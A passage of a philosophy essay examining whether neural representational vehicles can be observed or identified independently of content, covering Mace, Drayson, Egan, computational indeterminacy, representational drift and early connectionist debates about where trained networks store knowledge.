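Thomson and Piccinini think that neuroscientists routinely observe representations and don't need to infer them from a theory. They set three criteria for a sensory representation. The signal must carry information about something outside the system, a range of similar signals must map systematically onto a range of similar external states, and the system must use the signals to guide behaviour. For motor representations, the signals must correlate with a future state, map systematically onto such states, and cause the movements that bring them about. They argue that experiments have established beyond reasonable doubt that many neural systems meet these criteria. Their examples include retinal cells that respond to a particular feature, such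 as movement from left to right, and prefrontal neurons that keep responding after a stimulus has gone.

Marco Facchin disagrees. In *Neural Representations Unobserved* (2024), he focuses on structural representations, which represent things by resembling them, as a map does. The parts of such a vehicle must correspond one to one with parts of its target, so a map with a single dot for both Paris and Rome would fail. A relation among the vehicle's parts must also match a relation among the target's parts, so a map with Rome north of Paris would fail too. Facchin looks for vehicles that meet both requirements in the activity of single neurons, in the brain's sensory and motor maps, and in activation spaces (state spaces for groups of neurons), and concludes that nobody has observed any.

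This is a problem for Thomson and Piccinini because they explain what representations do partly by this sort of resemblance. But they could drop resemblance and keep their other criteria, and then the same recordings would count as observations of representations. So whether anyone has observed a representation depends on a theory of what representations are.

Drayson (2025) argues in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits* that even when researchers measure a neuron's activity with an electrode, they have to infer that the activity is a representation, much as someone who sees puddles infers that it has rained. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is much less direct than an electrode, because it detects changes in blood oxygen and researchers have to infer the neural activity as well.

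Mace assumes for the sake of argument that vehicles aren't directly observable. If they are observable, she says, the problem of re-identification arises for the observations. She is right that seeing a pattern once isn't enough to know when you have seen it again.

Mace's argument has less force when the standard of similarity comes from well-tested knowledge about how the signals arise. For example, researchers can record from one neuron with an electrode and a calcium-sensitive dye at the same moment. The electrode shows sharp spikes and the dye a slower glow, but researchers don't have to invent a standard for matching the two, because they know that calcium enters a neuron when it fires.

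### Manipulating representations

The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that using a thing is better evidence of its existence than seeing it. Physicists have sprayed electrons onto a supercooled niobium ball to change its charge, and this convinced Hacking that electrons are real. His view, entity realism, is that scientists can know that something exists without accepting any particular theory of it.

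Nanay (2019), in *Entity Realism About Mental Representations*, extends this to representations. He holds that the more evidence we have of a thing's causal powers, the more reason we have to think it real, and that we should accept that a representation exists if changing what it represents directly changes behaviour. According to Drayson, Nanay's main examples come from experiments on reaching and grasping, in which people adjusted the path of their arm or the width of their grip when the experimenters changed the position or size of an object.

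Drayson objects that these experimenters manipulated the objects and only inferred that a representation had changed too, which is quite unlike spraying electrons. She finds closer parallels in experiments that Thomson and Piccinini cite. In one, researchers electrically stimulated clusters of monkey neurons that respond to movement in a particular direction, and the monkeys made significantly more eye movements in that direction. In another, surgeons damaged the part of monkeys' motor cortex that is active in arm movements. The monkeys got worse at reaching for and grasping food, in proportion to the volume of white matter removed.

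These experiments clearly manipulated something inside the brain, but Mace replies that nobody knows exactly what. An electric current affects many cells at once and can change both how often they fire and when. The eye movements therefore show that the stimulated tissue matters, but not which of its properties carries the direction.

Mace doesn't discuss a reply from entity realists, who say we can know *that* electrons exist without being sure *what* they are. A vehicle realist could likewise say that something in the stimulated tissue represents direction, even if nobody can yet tell whether it is a firing rate, a pattern of timing or the joint activity of the cluster. Her argument would then count against claims to have identified particular vehicles, but not against the claim that vehicles exist.

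This rejoinder is good, but it has limits. Hacking was talking about devices that use "well-understood causal properties of electrons", and neuroscientists understand vehicles far less well. Drayson adds that a sceptic can accept everything these experiments show about neurons and still deny that the neurons represent anything. She also points out that an experiment manipulates particular neurons on a particular occasion, whereas calling a state a vehicle means saying which other states are of the same type. Re-identification requires knowing that two states are of the same type. Without it, manipulation can support a thin realism about vehicles, but not realism about which vehicles a brain has.

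### Four conditions for sorting vehicles into types

Premise 3 is about what neuroscientists do, and Mace gives many examples. They smooth spike trains, average the spikes from a grid of electrodes, or average the results from a group of animals. In her later essay, Mace adds that they may define an ensemble by the percentage of neurons active in a region, or count the growth of two dendritic spines as similar if it falls within a certain range of volumes. They need methods like these even to find a pattern twice in the same animal with the same probe.

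Chirimuuta (2024), in *Evaluating Neural Representations*, argues that the brain's complexity pushes scientists towards methods and models that drastically simplify what they study. She thinks philosophers must keep this in mind when they draw conclusions from neuroscience. A pattern may look simple because the brain is simple in that respect, or because the method removed the complexity.

To work out what would make one way of coarse-graining better than another, Mace starts from four conditions that Shea set in 2007 for sorting the vehicles of connectionist networks into types, and generalises them to brains.

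| Shea's conditions for networks | Mace's conditions for brains |
|---|---|
| The type captures an underlying property of the mechanism by which the network performs its task | The type identifies a property of the mechanism by which the pattern performs its role in an experimental task |
| It leaves out individual weights and particular patterns of activation | It leaves out particular patterns of activation and the detailed form of individual units |
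| Different networks trained on the same task can share it | Researchers can re-identify it in other systems that perform the same role |
| It helps to explain how the network gets new samples right, outside its training set | It helps to explain the system's ability to perform the task |

An earlier version of Shea's list appears in his doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), where he explains why he wanted each condition. He observes that networks with the same layout and training usually end up with quite different weights, because the result depends on their random starting weights and the order in which they receive the examples. One network's weights are enough to predict everything it will do, but they can't explain how several networks all manage the same task. Shea therefore looked for a description of the mechanism that leaves out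 the individual weights. His candidate was a description in terms of clusters of points in state space.

Shea added the fourth condition to answer sceptics who think a network merely fits the examples it has seen. A network that did only this should do badly on new examples, yet trained networks often do well. He wanted vehicles that help to explain this success.

Mace's fourth condition drops Shea's mention of new samples, which makes it much weaker. A researcher might record 100 patterns of activity from a mouse, some just before it pressed a lever and some when it didn't. With enough freedom to decide which differences to ignore, the researcher can always find a rule that separates the two groups perfectly. But if the same rule also sorts the next 100 patterns correctly, that freedom can't explain its success. A vehicle realist could therefore restore Shea's condition to reject arbitrary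 coarse-graining. The condition still wouldn't reject everything it should, since firing rates, spike timing and blood oxygen might all predict the next lever press.

Mace partly anticipates this. She says that finding a pattern in other systems will often vindicate the choice of which details to leave out. But she doesn't think finding the pattern elsewhere is enough, because the brain may not use it to represent anything.

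### Can coarse-graining find something real?

According to Premise 4, researchers can go wrong in several ways, such as grouping patterns that they should have kept apart or leaving out a detail that the brain relies on. For example, averaging over 100 milliseconds hides the difference in timing between the two spike trains in the previous section.

Coarse-graining can also weaken the case for robustness. The figure of one in 1,000 assumed that the three methods made independent errors. If all three average over the same 100 milliseconds, they will miss the same differences in timing, and their agreement will not be evidence about whether timing matters.

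But every science coarse-grains, and what it finds is often real. The temperature of a gas depends on the average energy of its molecules' motion, not on which molecule is moving at which speed, so countless arrangements of molecules have the same temperature. This doesn't show that temperature exists only relative to our interests, because two samples of the same gas at the same temperature and pressure will expand, conduct heat and melt ice in the same way, whatever their individual molecules are doing.

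A way of coarse-graining is harmless if the differences it ignores don't affect what the system does next. Drayson's criterion for vehicles is much the same. Researchers could test this by stimulating a neuron at the same average rate but with different timing, and seeing whether the cells downstream, or the animal, respond differently. If they don't, averaging has lost nothing that matters for that response.

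Mace doesn't discuss the comparison with other sciences, but some of what she says suggests the reply that physicists have a theory of which details of a gas they can ignore, while neuroscientists have no such theory of vehicles. She expects theorising about neural representations to determine which ways of coarse-graining are legitimate. This is sensible, but it makes premise 4 a claim about the current state of neuroscience, and a better theory could make the premise false. Mace's position is also compatible with realism about vehicles. Frances Egan, who is a realist, accepts in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies* that identifying vehicles is a considerable theoretical achievement, and she sees no conflict between this and her realism.

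Daniel Dennett's 1991 paper *Real Patterns* offers a more radical defence. Dennett proposed that a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described in less space than it takes to list every item. Suppose someone records 100 neurons in 1,000 time bins and marks each neuron as active or inactive in each bin, with the neurons active about half the time. The full list has 100,000 entries, each taking one bit. Suppose also that a short rule gets all but 1,000 of them right. It takes about 17 bits to say where each exception is, so the rule and its exceptions need little more than 17,000 bits. On Dennett's account, the rule describes a real pattern and the exceptions are noise.

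Mace's critics could use this defence, and she doesn't address it. If Dennett is right, we often discover what is there by ignoring detail, and a pattern's coarseness is no evidence that it isn't real. His account also doesn't require anyone to have noticed the pattern.

Dennett allows that two people can find different real patterns in the same data, one simple with many exceptions and the other more complicated with fewer. A brain might then contain many real patterns for each content, and vehicle realists would still have to say which of them is the vehicle.

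A pattern can also be real without being of any use to the brain. An fMRI image consists of voxels, small blocks of tissue whose boundaries depend on the scanner. Drayson reports Adina Roskies's argument that voxel values are experimental constructions and don't meet the realist's criteria for vehicles. The values may be easy to compress and recur reliably across scans, but neurons don't respond to voxels. Researchers therefore have to combine Dennett's test with evidence that something in the brain responds to the pattern.

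### When the cells change

In some parts of the brain, the set of neurons that responds to a stimulus or takes part in a task changes over days or weeks, even when the experimenters change nothing. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. It is a hard case for vehicle realism because researchers can use the same tool on the same animal doing the same task and still not find the same pattern.

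In 2017, Laura Driscoll and colleagues reported a well-known example in mice that had learned to find their way through a virtual maze by remembering a cue. Using a microscope that detects calcium in individual cells, they recorded from the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in decisions and navigation. Neurons there fire in sequences that differ with the mouse's choice in this task. The review *Probing Cortical Activity During Head-Fixed Behavior* describes the activity as mostly stable within a day but reorganised over weeks. Sapien Labs, a research organisation, describes a figure based on these recordings in which the most active cells on day 1 are not the most active on day 10 or day 20. The mice nevertheless performed consistently. According to Medical Xpress (2017), the researchers had expected much more stability in neurons that link sensory cues to action, and they suggested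 that the flexibility helps the brain take in new information.

Something similar may happen in people. *Tastes and retronasal odours evoke a shared flavour-specific neural code* reports on scans of the insula, a part of the cortex that responds to taste. The researchers trained a decoder, a program that guesses what someone is tasting from the pattern of activity. It did worse when they trained it on one day and tested it on another than when they did both on the same day. The estimated difference was 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.237, so the evidence is fairly weak. They found no significant drop for odours. The patterns consist of voxels, each covering many cells, so they can't show whether individual cells changed their responses.

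Drift isn't universal. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that responses to smells stayed relatively stable over several months, both in single neurons and across the population. Experience also affects the rate of drift. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* cites a finding that smelling an odour every day halves the rate of drift for that odour in the piriform cortex, which receives signals from the olfactory bulb. In the hippocampus, however, some studies have found that experience makes responses less stable.

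If the cells change and the animal still does the task, the relations among the responses may be what stays the same. *Representational maps in the brain* describes recordings from several hundred neurons in the mouse piriform cortex, in which similar odours produced similar patterns of activity. These similarities could remain even when individual cells changed a great deal.

An invented example with four neurons shows how this would work. The numbers in brackets are their activity levels.

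| Odour | Day 1 | Day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon | (5, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 5, 1) |
| Orange | (4, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 4, 2) |
| Fish | (0, 6, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 6) |

We can measure how much two odours differ by adding up the differences in each neuron's activity, ignoring minus signs. On day 1, lemon and orange differ by 1 + 1 = 2, lemon and fish by 5 + 5 = 10, and orange and fish by 4 + 4 = 8. The results are the same on day 20, although a completely different set of neurons is active. If we identify vehicles by the relations between them, the brain has kept the same vehicles.

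Suppose a downstream neuron subtracts the second neuron's activity from the first's. On day 1 it gets 4 for lemon, 2 for orange and −6 for fish, so it can tell citrus from fish. On day 20 it gets 0 for all three. The relations have survived, but this neuron can no longer use them. It would have to change its connections and subtract the fourth neuron's activity from the third's, which would give 4, 2 and −6 again.

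Drayson's criterion gives no clear answer here, because it counts two states as the same vehicle if the system's mechanisms treat them alike, and those mechanisms have changed. Both the old and the new connections treat lemon on day 1 differently from lemon on day 20. The two states have the same effect only if each is paired with the connections that existed at the time. A realist could revise the criterion to allow for this, but would then have to say when a downstream mechanism is still the same mechanism after its connections change.

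A second proposal, from the theoretical neuroscientist Raoul-Martin Memmesheimer and his colleagues, allows for such changes. They suggest that groups of neurons gradually swap members through random activity and the turnover of synapses. Because the swaps are gradual, the brain can keep adjusting its connections so that the group's inputs and outputs remain consistent. On this model, a place in the network persists while different neurons occupy it at different times. Researchers could then trace a vehicle through drift by following the group from one swap to the next, but if they recorded only on day 1 and day 20, they would see two groups that seemed unrelated.

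Mace allows that drift doesn't by itself refute vehicle realism. She says a changed pattern need not mean a changed vehicle, especially since nobody has determined which properties make a pattern the vehicle it is. She also cites Sarah Robins for the separate point that a vehicle can change without its content changing.

But Robins also shows, in *Fixed Engrams and Reconsolidation*, that whether an engram counts as the same one over time depends on the standard of sameness. She compares two theories of what happens to a memory after learning. On the first, recalling a memory makes it open to change, and the engram remains the same as long as the same neurons are involved, even if its content changes. On the second, the engram moves from the hippocampus to the neocortex, and it remains the same as long as the content or behaviour does, even if the neurons change. She thinks experiments can't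 decide between these standards, because the choice depends on what we want to use the concept of an engram for.

If she is right, we could not tell whether a mouse's engram had survived even with a complete record of every neuron in its brain. The problem would then go beyond the ignorance that Mace describes. A realist could reply that both standards pick out something real, one a lasting group of cells and the other a lasting role, and that we only have to decide which to call the engram. Choosing the role is awkward for realists such as Egan, who treat content as a gloss, because it uses the memory's content to decide whether its vehicle is still the same.

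## Whether a vehicle can be identified without its content

Frances Egan is a realist about vehicles but treats content as a gloss. Her position is consistent only if researchers can identify a vehicle without specifying its content. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2018), she uses a machine that adds to show how she thinks this works.

### Two mappings

Suppose a device has two input wires and two output wires, each carrying between 0 and 10 volts. The first output goes above 5 volts only when both inputs are above 5. The second goes above 5 volts only when exactly one input is. Egan would describe this device with two mappings:

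1. The realization function maps physical states to vehicles. Here it groups all voltages below 5 as "low" and all those above 5 as "high". Inputs of 7 and 9 volts differ physically from inputs of 6 and 8, but both pairs count as high and high.
2. The interpretation function maps vehicles to numbers. Low is 0, high is 1, and the two outputs are the digits of a binary number, in which 01 is one and 10 is two.

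If the inputs are 7 and 9 volts, the first output goes high and the second stays low. Under the interpretation, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the output is 10, which is two in binary. Only the voltages cause anything. The device adds because its causal steps match the arithmetic for every pair of inputs.

Egan calls the numbers mathematical content and distinguishes them from cognitive content, which is about the outside world. If someone wired the inputs to pressure pads in two doorways, an output of 10 might mean that two people are coming in. If the inputs were wired to smoke detectors, it might mean two fires. The device would compute the same function in both cases.

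Egan leaves cognitive content out of what she calls the theory proper. The theory proper covers the function a mechanism computes, the structures and processes that compute it, and how its internal states vary with the environment. She thinks this is enough to explain why an animal succeeds or fails at a task. She assigns cognitive content to an "intentional gloss", an informal description that connects the mechanism to the ability researchers set out to explain, such as seeing or grasping.

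This gives her a quick answer to the puzzle about the frog. Someone explaining the frog's place in its environment will probably say that its neural state represents a fly, while someone explaining how its visual system works may say it represents a small dark moving thing. Neither is the one correct content, but the choice is constrained. For example, nobody could justify interpreting a system's states as share prices unless those states tracked the market.

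Egan considers vehicles as real as genes. Biologists group chemically different structures by their power to produce proteins, ignoring many other chemical details. The realization function similarly groups neural states by their role in processing. Egan argues that in both cases we should be realists about the groups if the theory is well confirmed.

### Regrouping the voltages

The realization function above used a threshold of 5 volts, which was easy to justify because the device responded to nothing else. But in 2001 the philosopher Oron Shagrir described a device for which the threshold could be set in more than one place. Dewhurst (2016) sets out the details in *Individuation Without Representation*.

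This device distinguishes three levels of voltage: low (below 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (above 5). If both inputs are low, both outputs are low. The first output is high only if both inputs are high, and the second is high only if exactly one is. Otherwise the outputs are middle. The last two columns of the table show what happens when we sort the three levels into two groups labeled 0 and 1.

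| Inputs, in either order | Output 1 | Output 2 | Line at 5 volts | Line at 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | low | 0 + 0 = 00 | 0, 0 gives 0, 0 |
| low, middle | middle | middle | 0 + 0 = 00 | 0, 1 gives 1, 1 |
| low, high | middle | high | 0 + 1 = 01 | 0, 1 gives 1, 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | middle | 0 + 0 = 00 | 1, 1 gives 1, 1 |
| middle, high | middle | high | 0 + 1 = 01 | 1, 1 gives 1, 1 |
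| high, high | high | middle | 1 + 1 = 10 | 1, 1 gives 1, 1 |

The device adds if we draw the line between 0 and 1 at 5 volts. If we draw it at 2.5 volts instead, both outputs are 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so each output computes the logical function OR and the device doesn't add. Both descriptions are true of the same device at the same moment.

Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of computation. Copeland and Shagrir (2026) define it in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* as a case in which a physical system potentially computes several functions and there is no fact of the matter about which one it actually computes. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) say in *The indeterminacy of computation* that this is common. Their main example is a gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high. The gate computes AND if high means true, and OR if high means false, because the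 output is then false only when both inputs are false.

Swapping true and false in their gate changes what the groups of voltages stand for but leaves the groups as they were, whereas moving the line in Shagrir's device from 5 volts to 2.5 changes the groups themselves. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, call the swap interpretative indeterminacy and the regrouping functional indeterminacy. A slide rule is a practical example of interpretative indeterminacy. It adds lengths, but its users read the result as a product because the scales are logarithmic. Egan can accept any amount of this and remain a realist about vehicles. Functional indeterminacy is more of a threat to her realism because each grouping gives a different set of candidate vehicles.

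Fresco and colleagues insist that researchers can't group physical states however they like, because a proposed grouping is a scientific hypothesis that must be tested like any other. Interpretative indeterminacy also has limits. For example, a NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, is still a NOT gate if we swap the labels. Fresco and colleagues don't consider indeterminacy a problem, and they speculate that a brain might exploit it by using one structure for several tasks.

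*In defense of the semantic view of computation* (Shagrir, 2020) argues that content settles how the voltages in Shagrir's device are grouped. If the voltages stand for numbers to be added, the line between groups belongs at 5 volts. That would be a problem for Egan, because her vehicles would then depend on the content she wanted to leave out.

Dewhurst thinks the physical facts are enough to identify a vehicle. On his view, the device has three kinds of vehicle because it responds to three levels of voltage, and both ways of sorting them into two groups discard differences that affect what the device does. He admits that, taken to its extreme, his view might imply that no two physical machines perform the same computation, and he isn't sure how best to respond. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions. This would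 be a serious problem for neuroscientists, who need to find the same vehicle in different brains.

We could also look at what the device is connected to. Suppose each output wire leads to a lamp that lights above 5 volts. The lamps show the sum in binary, and changing an input from low to middle never affects them. If the lamps light above 2.5 volts instead, both come on whenever at least one input is above 2.5 volts, and changing an input from middle to high never affects them. By Drayson's criterion, the lamps therefore determine which voltages are grouped together, and nobody has to say what the voltages mean.

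Egan gives a similar reply to Shagrir, whose *On Egan’s Conception of Computation* describes a hypothetical gate that connects two touch sensors to a robot arm. In one arrangement, high voltage goes with pressure and the arm moves if either sensor is pressed. In the other, low voltage goes with pressure and the arm moves only if both are pressed. The gate is the same in both, but we explain the first arm's movements by saying that the gate computes OR, and the second's by saying that it computes AND. Shagrir concludes that the content of the voltages makes the difference. In *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the difference comes from "straightforwardly causal" facts about how the sensors and voltages affect the arm.

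Egan seems right about this. A technician could trace the wires and find everything that distinguishes the two arrangements without any theory of meaning. Shagrir also argues that the same indeterminacy can arise again for the whole system, including the sensors and arm. For example, we could ask why it matters whether a lamp is on or off, but not exactly how bright it is. But the chain eventually reaches behaviour, and researchers usually know which differences in behaviour they want to explain. In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue that scientists can single out one computational description with the methods they already use to confirm physical hypotheses.

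### Looking for correlates

Mace and Roskies object that neuroscientists rely on content to find vehicles, because nobody can trace all the connections in a brain. Researchers start with an experimental variable, such as the onset of a cue or some feature of a stimulus, and look for neural signals that correlate with it. They provisionally take the signal to represent that variable and propose a computation. Then they revise their hypotheses about the signal, its content and the computation together.

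They think content plays such a large role in this process that calling it a mere gloss is "just a verbal maneuver". They allow that a finished theory might describe the brain in purely causal language, but they think an account of neuroscience based only on that theory would leave out how neuroscientists found the causal structures that Egan wants to be a realist about.

The first of Egan's two main replies is that experimental variables aren't contents. The angle of a bar on a screen is a fact about the screen, and whether a cell fires more at one angle than another is a fact about the cell and the screen. She includes such relations in the theory proper. They help determine what content a theorist will assign, but they still leave the theorist a choice, as the frog example shows.

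Her second point is that content can help researchers discover a vehicle without being essential to it. A vision scientist might guess that some cells in the visual cortex represent edges, use the guess to find the structures involved, and then work out precisely what makes them respond. "Edge" is a placeholder in this process, and the scientist may change it if it turns out not to be quite the right description.

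This second point is hard to dispute. A plumber may find a leaking pipe by looking for a damp patch on the ceiling, but the patch isn't part of the pipe. If Mace and Roskies are right about how neuroscientists work, neuroscientists need content to find vehicles, but it doesn't follow that the vehicles depend on content for their existence or boundaries.

The first point answers less of the objection. Suppose two researchers can measure the voltages in Shagrir's device but don't know what it is connected to. One looks for signals that track how many inputs are above 5 volts, and so divides the voltages at 5. The other looks for signals that track whether any input is above 2.5 volts, and so divides them at 2.5. Neither variable is a content, so Egan's distinction holds, but the choice of variable still affected which vehicles each researcher found.

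Egan accepts something close to this. In the discussion below her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a reader asks how theorists can select the relevant correlations without already interpreting the system. Egan answers that they begin with an ability they want to explain and test hypotheses about what the internal states track, and that explanatory relevance is "in part, a pragmatic notion". The reader concludes that pragmatism then runs through the whole theory, including the identification of mechanisms. Egan denies this, because an ability described in terms of meaning can be explained in terms that don't involve meaning.

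Mace and Roskies show that which vehicles researchers identify depends on which ability they are trying to explain, but Egan shows that this does not amount to dependence on content.

Egan holds that states function as vehicles only if an interpretation function assigns them contents, and that without one they would be "mere causal relays". By this definition, the voltages in the adder would not be vehicles if nobody had ever interpreted them, though they would still affect one another. A critic could fairly say that her account is realist about the causal structure, but makes it partly up to us whether the states in it are vehicles.

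Others doubt that vehicles can be sorted into types without reference to their content. Egan, by contrast, holds that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none. Suppose the auditory system smooths its input with the same mathematical function that the visual system uses to find edges. For Egan, this would be one kind of mechanism with two glosses. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, replies that it is an open question whether the states in the two systems are of the same kind. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and where. Orlandi has a point, but the barometer is one kind of thing if we sort instruments by construction and two if we sort them by use, so the example doesn't tell us how to sort brain states.

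### Vehicles without separate parts

In the adder, each digit has its own wire. Burnston argues in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience* that philosophers and neuroscientists often expect brains to be like this. He calls this idea "algorithmic homuncularism", the view that each content in an algorithm has its own part of the brain and each step is a causal interaction between those parts.

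Many neurons have mixed selectivity, which means they respond to several variables at once. Suppose neuron A fires at a rate of 10 + motion + colour, and neuron B at 10 + motion − colour, where "motion" and "colour" are numbers describing a stimulus. If motion is 4 and colour is 2, A fires at 16 and B at 12. Neither rate alone is enough to recover the motion, since A would also fire at 16 if motion were 2 and colour were 4. But the two rates together are enough to recover both variables, because A + B is always 20 plus twice the motion, and A − B is always twice the colour. In the state space with A and B as its axes, motion moves the activity along one diagonal and colour moves it along the other.

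Burnston's main example of this in a real brain is an experiment Mante and colleagues published in 2013. Monkeys watched a field of coloured dots, some of which moved together to the left or right. A cue indicated whether to judge the motion or the colour, and the monkeys answered by looking left or right. The correct answer was left for leftward motion in motion trials and for mostly red dots in colour trials. The same dots could therefore require opposite answers, depending on the cue.

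The researchers recorded from many cells in the prefrontal cortex, and the vast majority responded to more than one of four variables: the motion, the colour, the cue and the monkey's choice. There was no separate group of cells for each variable, so the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in state space along which the activity varies most. If two neurons' firing rates always rose and fell together, one direction would describe them both. The researchers kept the first 12 directions and found the combination of them that best followed each variable. This gave them axes for motion, colour, context and choice, each involving the whole population.

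They could then plot the population's path during a trial. In motion trials, leftward motion shifted the activity towards the left end of the choice axis, and rightward motion shifted it towards the right. Colour also affected the activity, but even a strong majority of one colour could occur with either choice. In colour trials, the roles of colour and motion were reversed. Information about the irrelevant feature reached these cells in both kinds of trial but didn't drive the decision.

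To see how this could happen, the researchers trained an artificial network in which units feed back to one another. Every unit received all the inputs, and the training rewarded correct choices without specifying how to reach them. For each context, the trained network had a line of states parallel to the choice axis, and its activity tended to return to that line. In the motion context, a brief pulse of motion moved the activity along the line, closer to a choice. A pulse of colour pushed the activity off the line, and it then returned to where it had been. In the colour context, the effects were reversed.

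Nicholas Shea interpreted this system as having one vehicle for the context and another for the input, with motion and colour as two dimensions of the input vehicle. Burnston asks why it shouldn't be one vehicle with three dimensions, or a separate vehicle for each variable. He sees nothing in the population that favours one way of dividing it over the others. He also finds no distinct stages in time, because the population has a position on every axis at every moment.

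He is still a realist about vehicles. On his definition, a neural system has distinct vehicles for several contents if variation in each has a distinct effect on the system's dynamics, and these effects let the system perform its task. Motion and colour meet this condition in the monkeys, so each has its own vehicle even though the same cells carry both.

This improves on looking for one patch of tissue for each content, but some of the evidence is indirect. The researchers applied the pulses to the artificial network, not to the monkeys. The recordings show that the monkeys' brains followed similar paths, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove that their brains work the same way.

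The definition also depends heavily on the task. In the example with two neurons, we could invent a variable equal to motion plus colour. Changing it while holding motion minus colour fixed would have a distinct effect, since A's firing rate would change and B's would not. The variable is ruled out as a content because no task requires the sum. Burnston accepts that reference to the task is unavoidable. For a realist, though, this is better than depending on a theorist's interests, because it is a fact about the monkeys that they had learned to judge motion or colour. It is harder to say what tasks a wild frog's brain performs.

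Burnston's approach also helps with the objection from Mace and Roskies, because researchers who start from the wrong variable can correct the mistake by analysing the whole population. He describes a study of monkeys choosing between rewards, in which some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex seemed to represent the value of the chosen option. Hunt and colleagues found that activity across the population rose faster when the value was high, and that once they accounted for this, the chosen value explained nothing more about the cells' responses. They suggested that the apparent signal was a by-product of how the population's activity develops. Researchers therefore had a reason, based on causal organisation, to reject a candidate vehicle that others had picked out by its presumed content.

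However, Burnston allows in a note that such representations may fit several algorithms, with no fact about which is right. If so, a brain could have determinate vehicles and still not perform one determinate computation.

### Pragmatism about both

Mace and Roskies suspect that Egan's combination of views is unstable. They expect it to collapse into either robust realism about representation or pragmatism about both vehicles and content. They cite Rosa Cao and Mazviita Chirimuuta as examples of the pragmatist option.

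In *‘Neuronal representation’ is not a defective concept*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa quote Cao as saying that we want neural representations to help us connect facts about wiring with the facts about interpretation that defined what we wanted to explain. If that is their purpose, the natural test of a proposed vehicle is how well it connects the two. Retinal neurons, for example, respond to pressure as well as light, which is why people see flashes when they press on their eyes. Because scientists are trying to explain vision, they say that these neurons represent light.

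Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa add that nobody yet knows whether the activity of single neurons, the dynamics of populations or some property of networks will explain cognition. They conclude that neuroscientists should tolerate an ambiguous concept of representation for now. Their argument supports pragmatism as a research method, but there may still be a fact about vehicles that better research will uncover.

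Chirimuuta's work on how neuroscientists simplify the brain suggests a deeper reason for pragmatism, since the vehicles in a simplified model may be partly a product of the simplification. In *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, her comment on Egan's book, Chirimuuta questions whether Egan is entitled to treat content as less real than causes. She argues that scientists restrict their explanations to causal relations from the start, so the absence of meaning from those explanations is not a discovery. This is a good reason not to dismiss content just because it is missing from a causal theory. But Egan has another reason for treating content and causes differently. Even given all the causal facts, assigning a content depends partly on the theorist's goals.

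Michael Kirchhoff attacks realism about vehicles more directly. In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, he points out that the mathematics in models of vision assumes infinite precision and noise-free input, which no neuron has. He thinks this rules out realism about computational vehicles too. Egan responds that the vehicles are the states or structures themselves, such as populations of neurons, and that they "must be real or there is no explanation". Kirchhoff compares such models to the ideal gas law, which ignores the forces between molecules. This comparison supports Egan's position more than his, because the gas is real even though the law idealises it. But it doesn't help identify which neural structures are the vehicles.

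A realist account of representation can also be based on its usefulness to scientists. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, argues that talk of representation helps scientists use a familiar domain as a model of an unfamiliar mechanism. For example, researchers who study the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical positions, describe one of its parts as representing an irregularity in the moon's motion. This description helps them propose how the part moves, and their proposal can be right or wrong whether or not the part "really" represents the moon. Richmond calls his account realist, although he offers no definition of representation.

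The charge of instability therefore seems too strong. A hiker and a geologist will draw different maps of the same hill because their interests differ, but those interests don't determine where the paths and rocks are. Egan can similarly say that our interests determine which ability to explain, and that the brain's causal organisation determines which structures explain it. Her view would face a problem if several groupings of neural states explained the same ability in the same animal equally well. Choosing one of them as the vehicle would then be a matter of convenience, and she could be a realist about the brain's causal structure but not about any particular vehicle in it.

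## Early debates about where a trained network keeps what it has learned

When neuroscientists fail to single out a vehicle in a brain, the limits of their instruments may be the reason. That explanation doesn't apply to a small artificial network, because its builders can inspect every weight. Philosophers nevertheless disagreed about where such networks keep what they have learned. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained a network to judge sentences about animals and found no separate part of it that held any one sentence. They argued that if human memory works in the same way, people have no beliefs.

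### Sixteen sentences and a seventeenth

Their Network A had 16 input units, one output unit and, between them, four hidden units. They coded each sentence as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for what it has. "Dogs have fur", for example, was 11000011 00001111. They trained the network by backpropagation, which repeatedly adjusts each weight to reduce the error. They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for all ten true sentences, such as "Fish have fins", and below 0.1 for all six false ones, such as "Cats have gills". The network also gave the right answers for two sentences that were not in its training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

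An older kind of memory model, the semantic network, has a separate node for each proposition, with links to the concepts involved, so deleting a node removes only that proposition. Network A has no such nodes, only 68 weights and a few constants added to the units' inputs. The codes for dogs, cats and fish all begin with two ones, so the weights from the first two input units affect the answer to every sentence. The seventh input unit is active only for dogs, but the training set had six sentences about dogs, so changing that unit's weights to remove the proposition that dogs have fur would also disturb the network's answers about their paws, fleas, legs, scales and fins.

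Ramsey and his co-authors then trained Network B on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and they could not identify any of the differences as the new piece of knowledge.

In their list of codes, only the code for eggs uses the ninth and tenth input units, an exception they don't discuss. An inactive input has no effect on the answer, and backpropagation doesn't change its weights. The eight weights from those two units therefore changed only because of the seventeenth sentence, and setting them to zero would leave the other sixteen answers unchanged. But this is an accident of the coding. The network also uses many shared weights to judge "Fish have eggs", and it has no weights that serve only "Dogs have fur".

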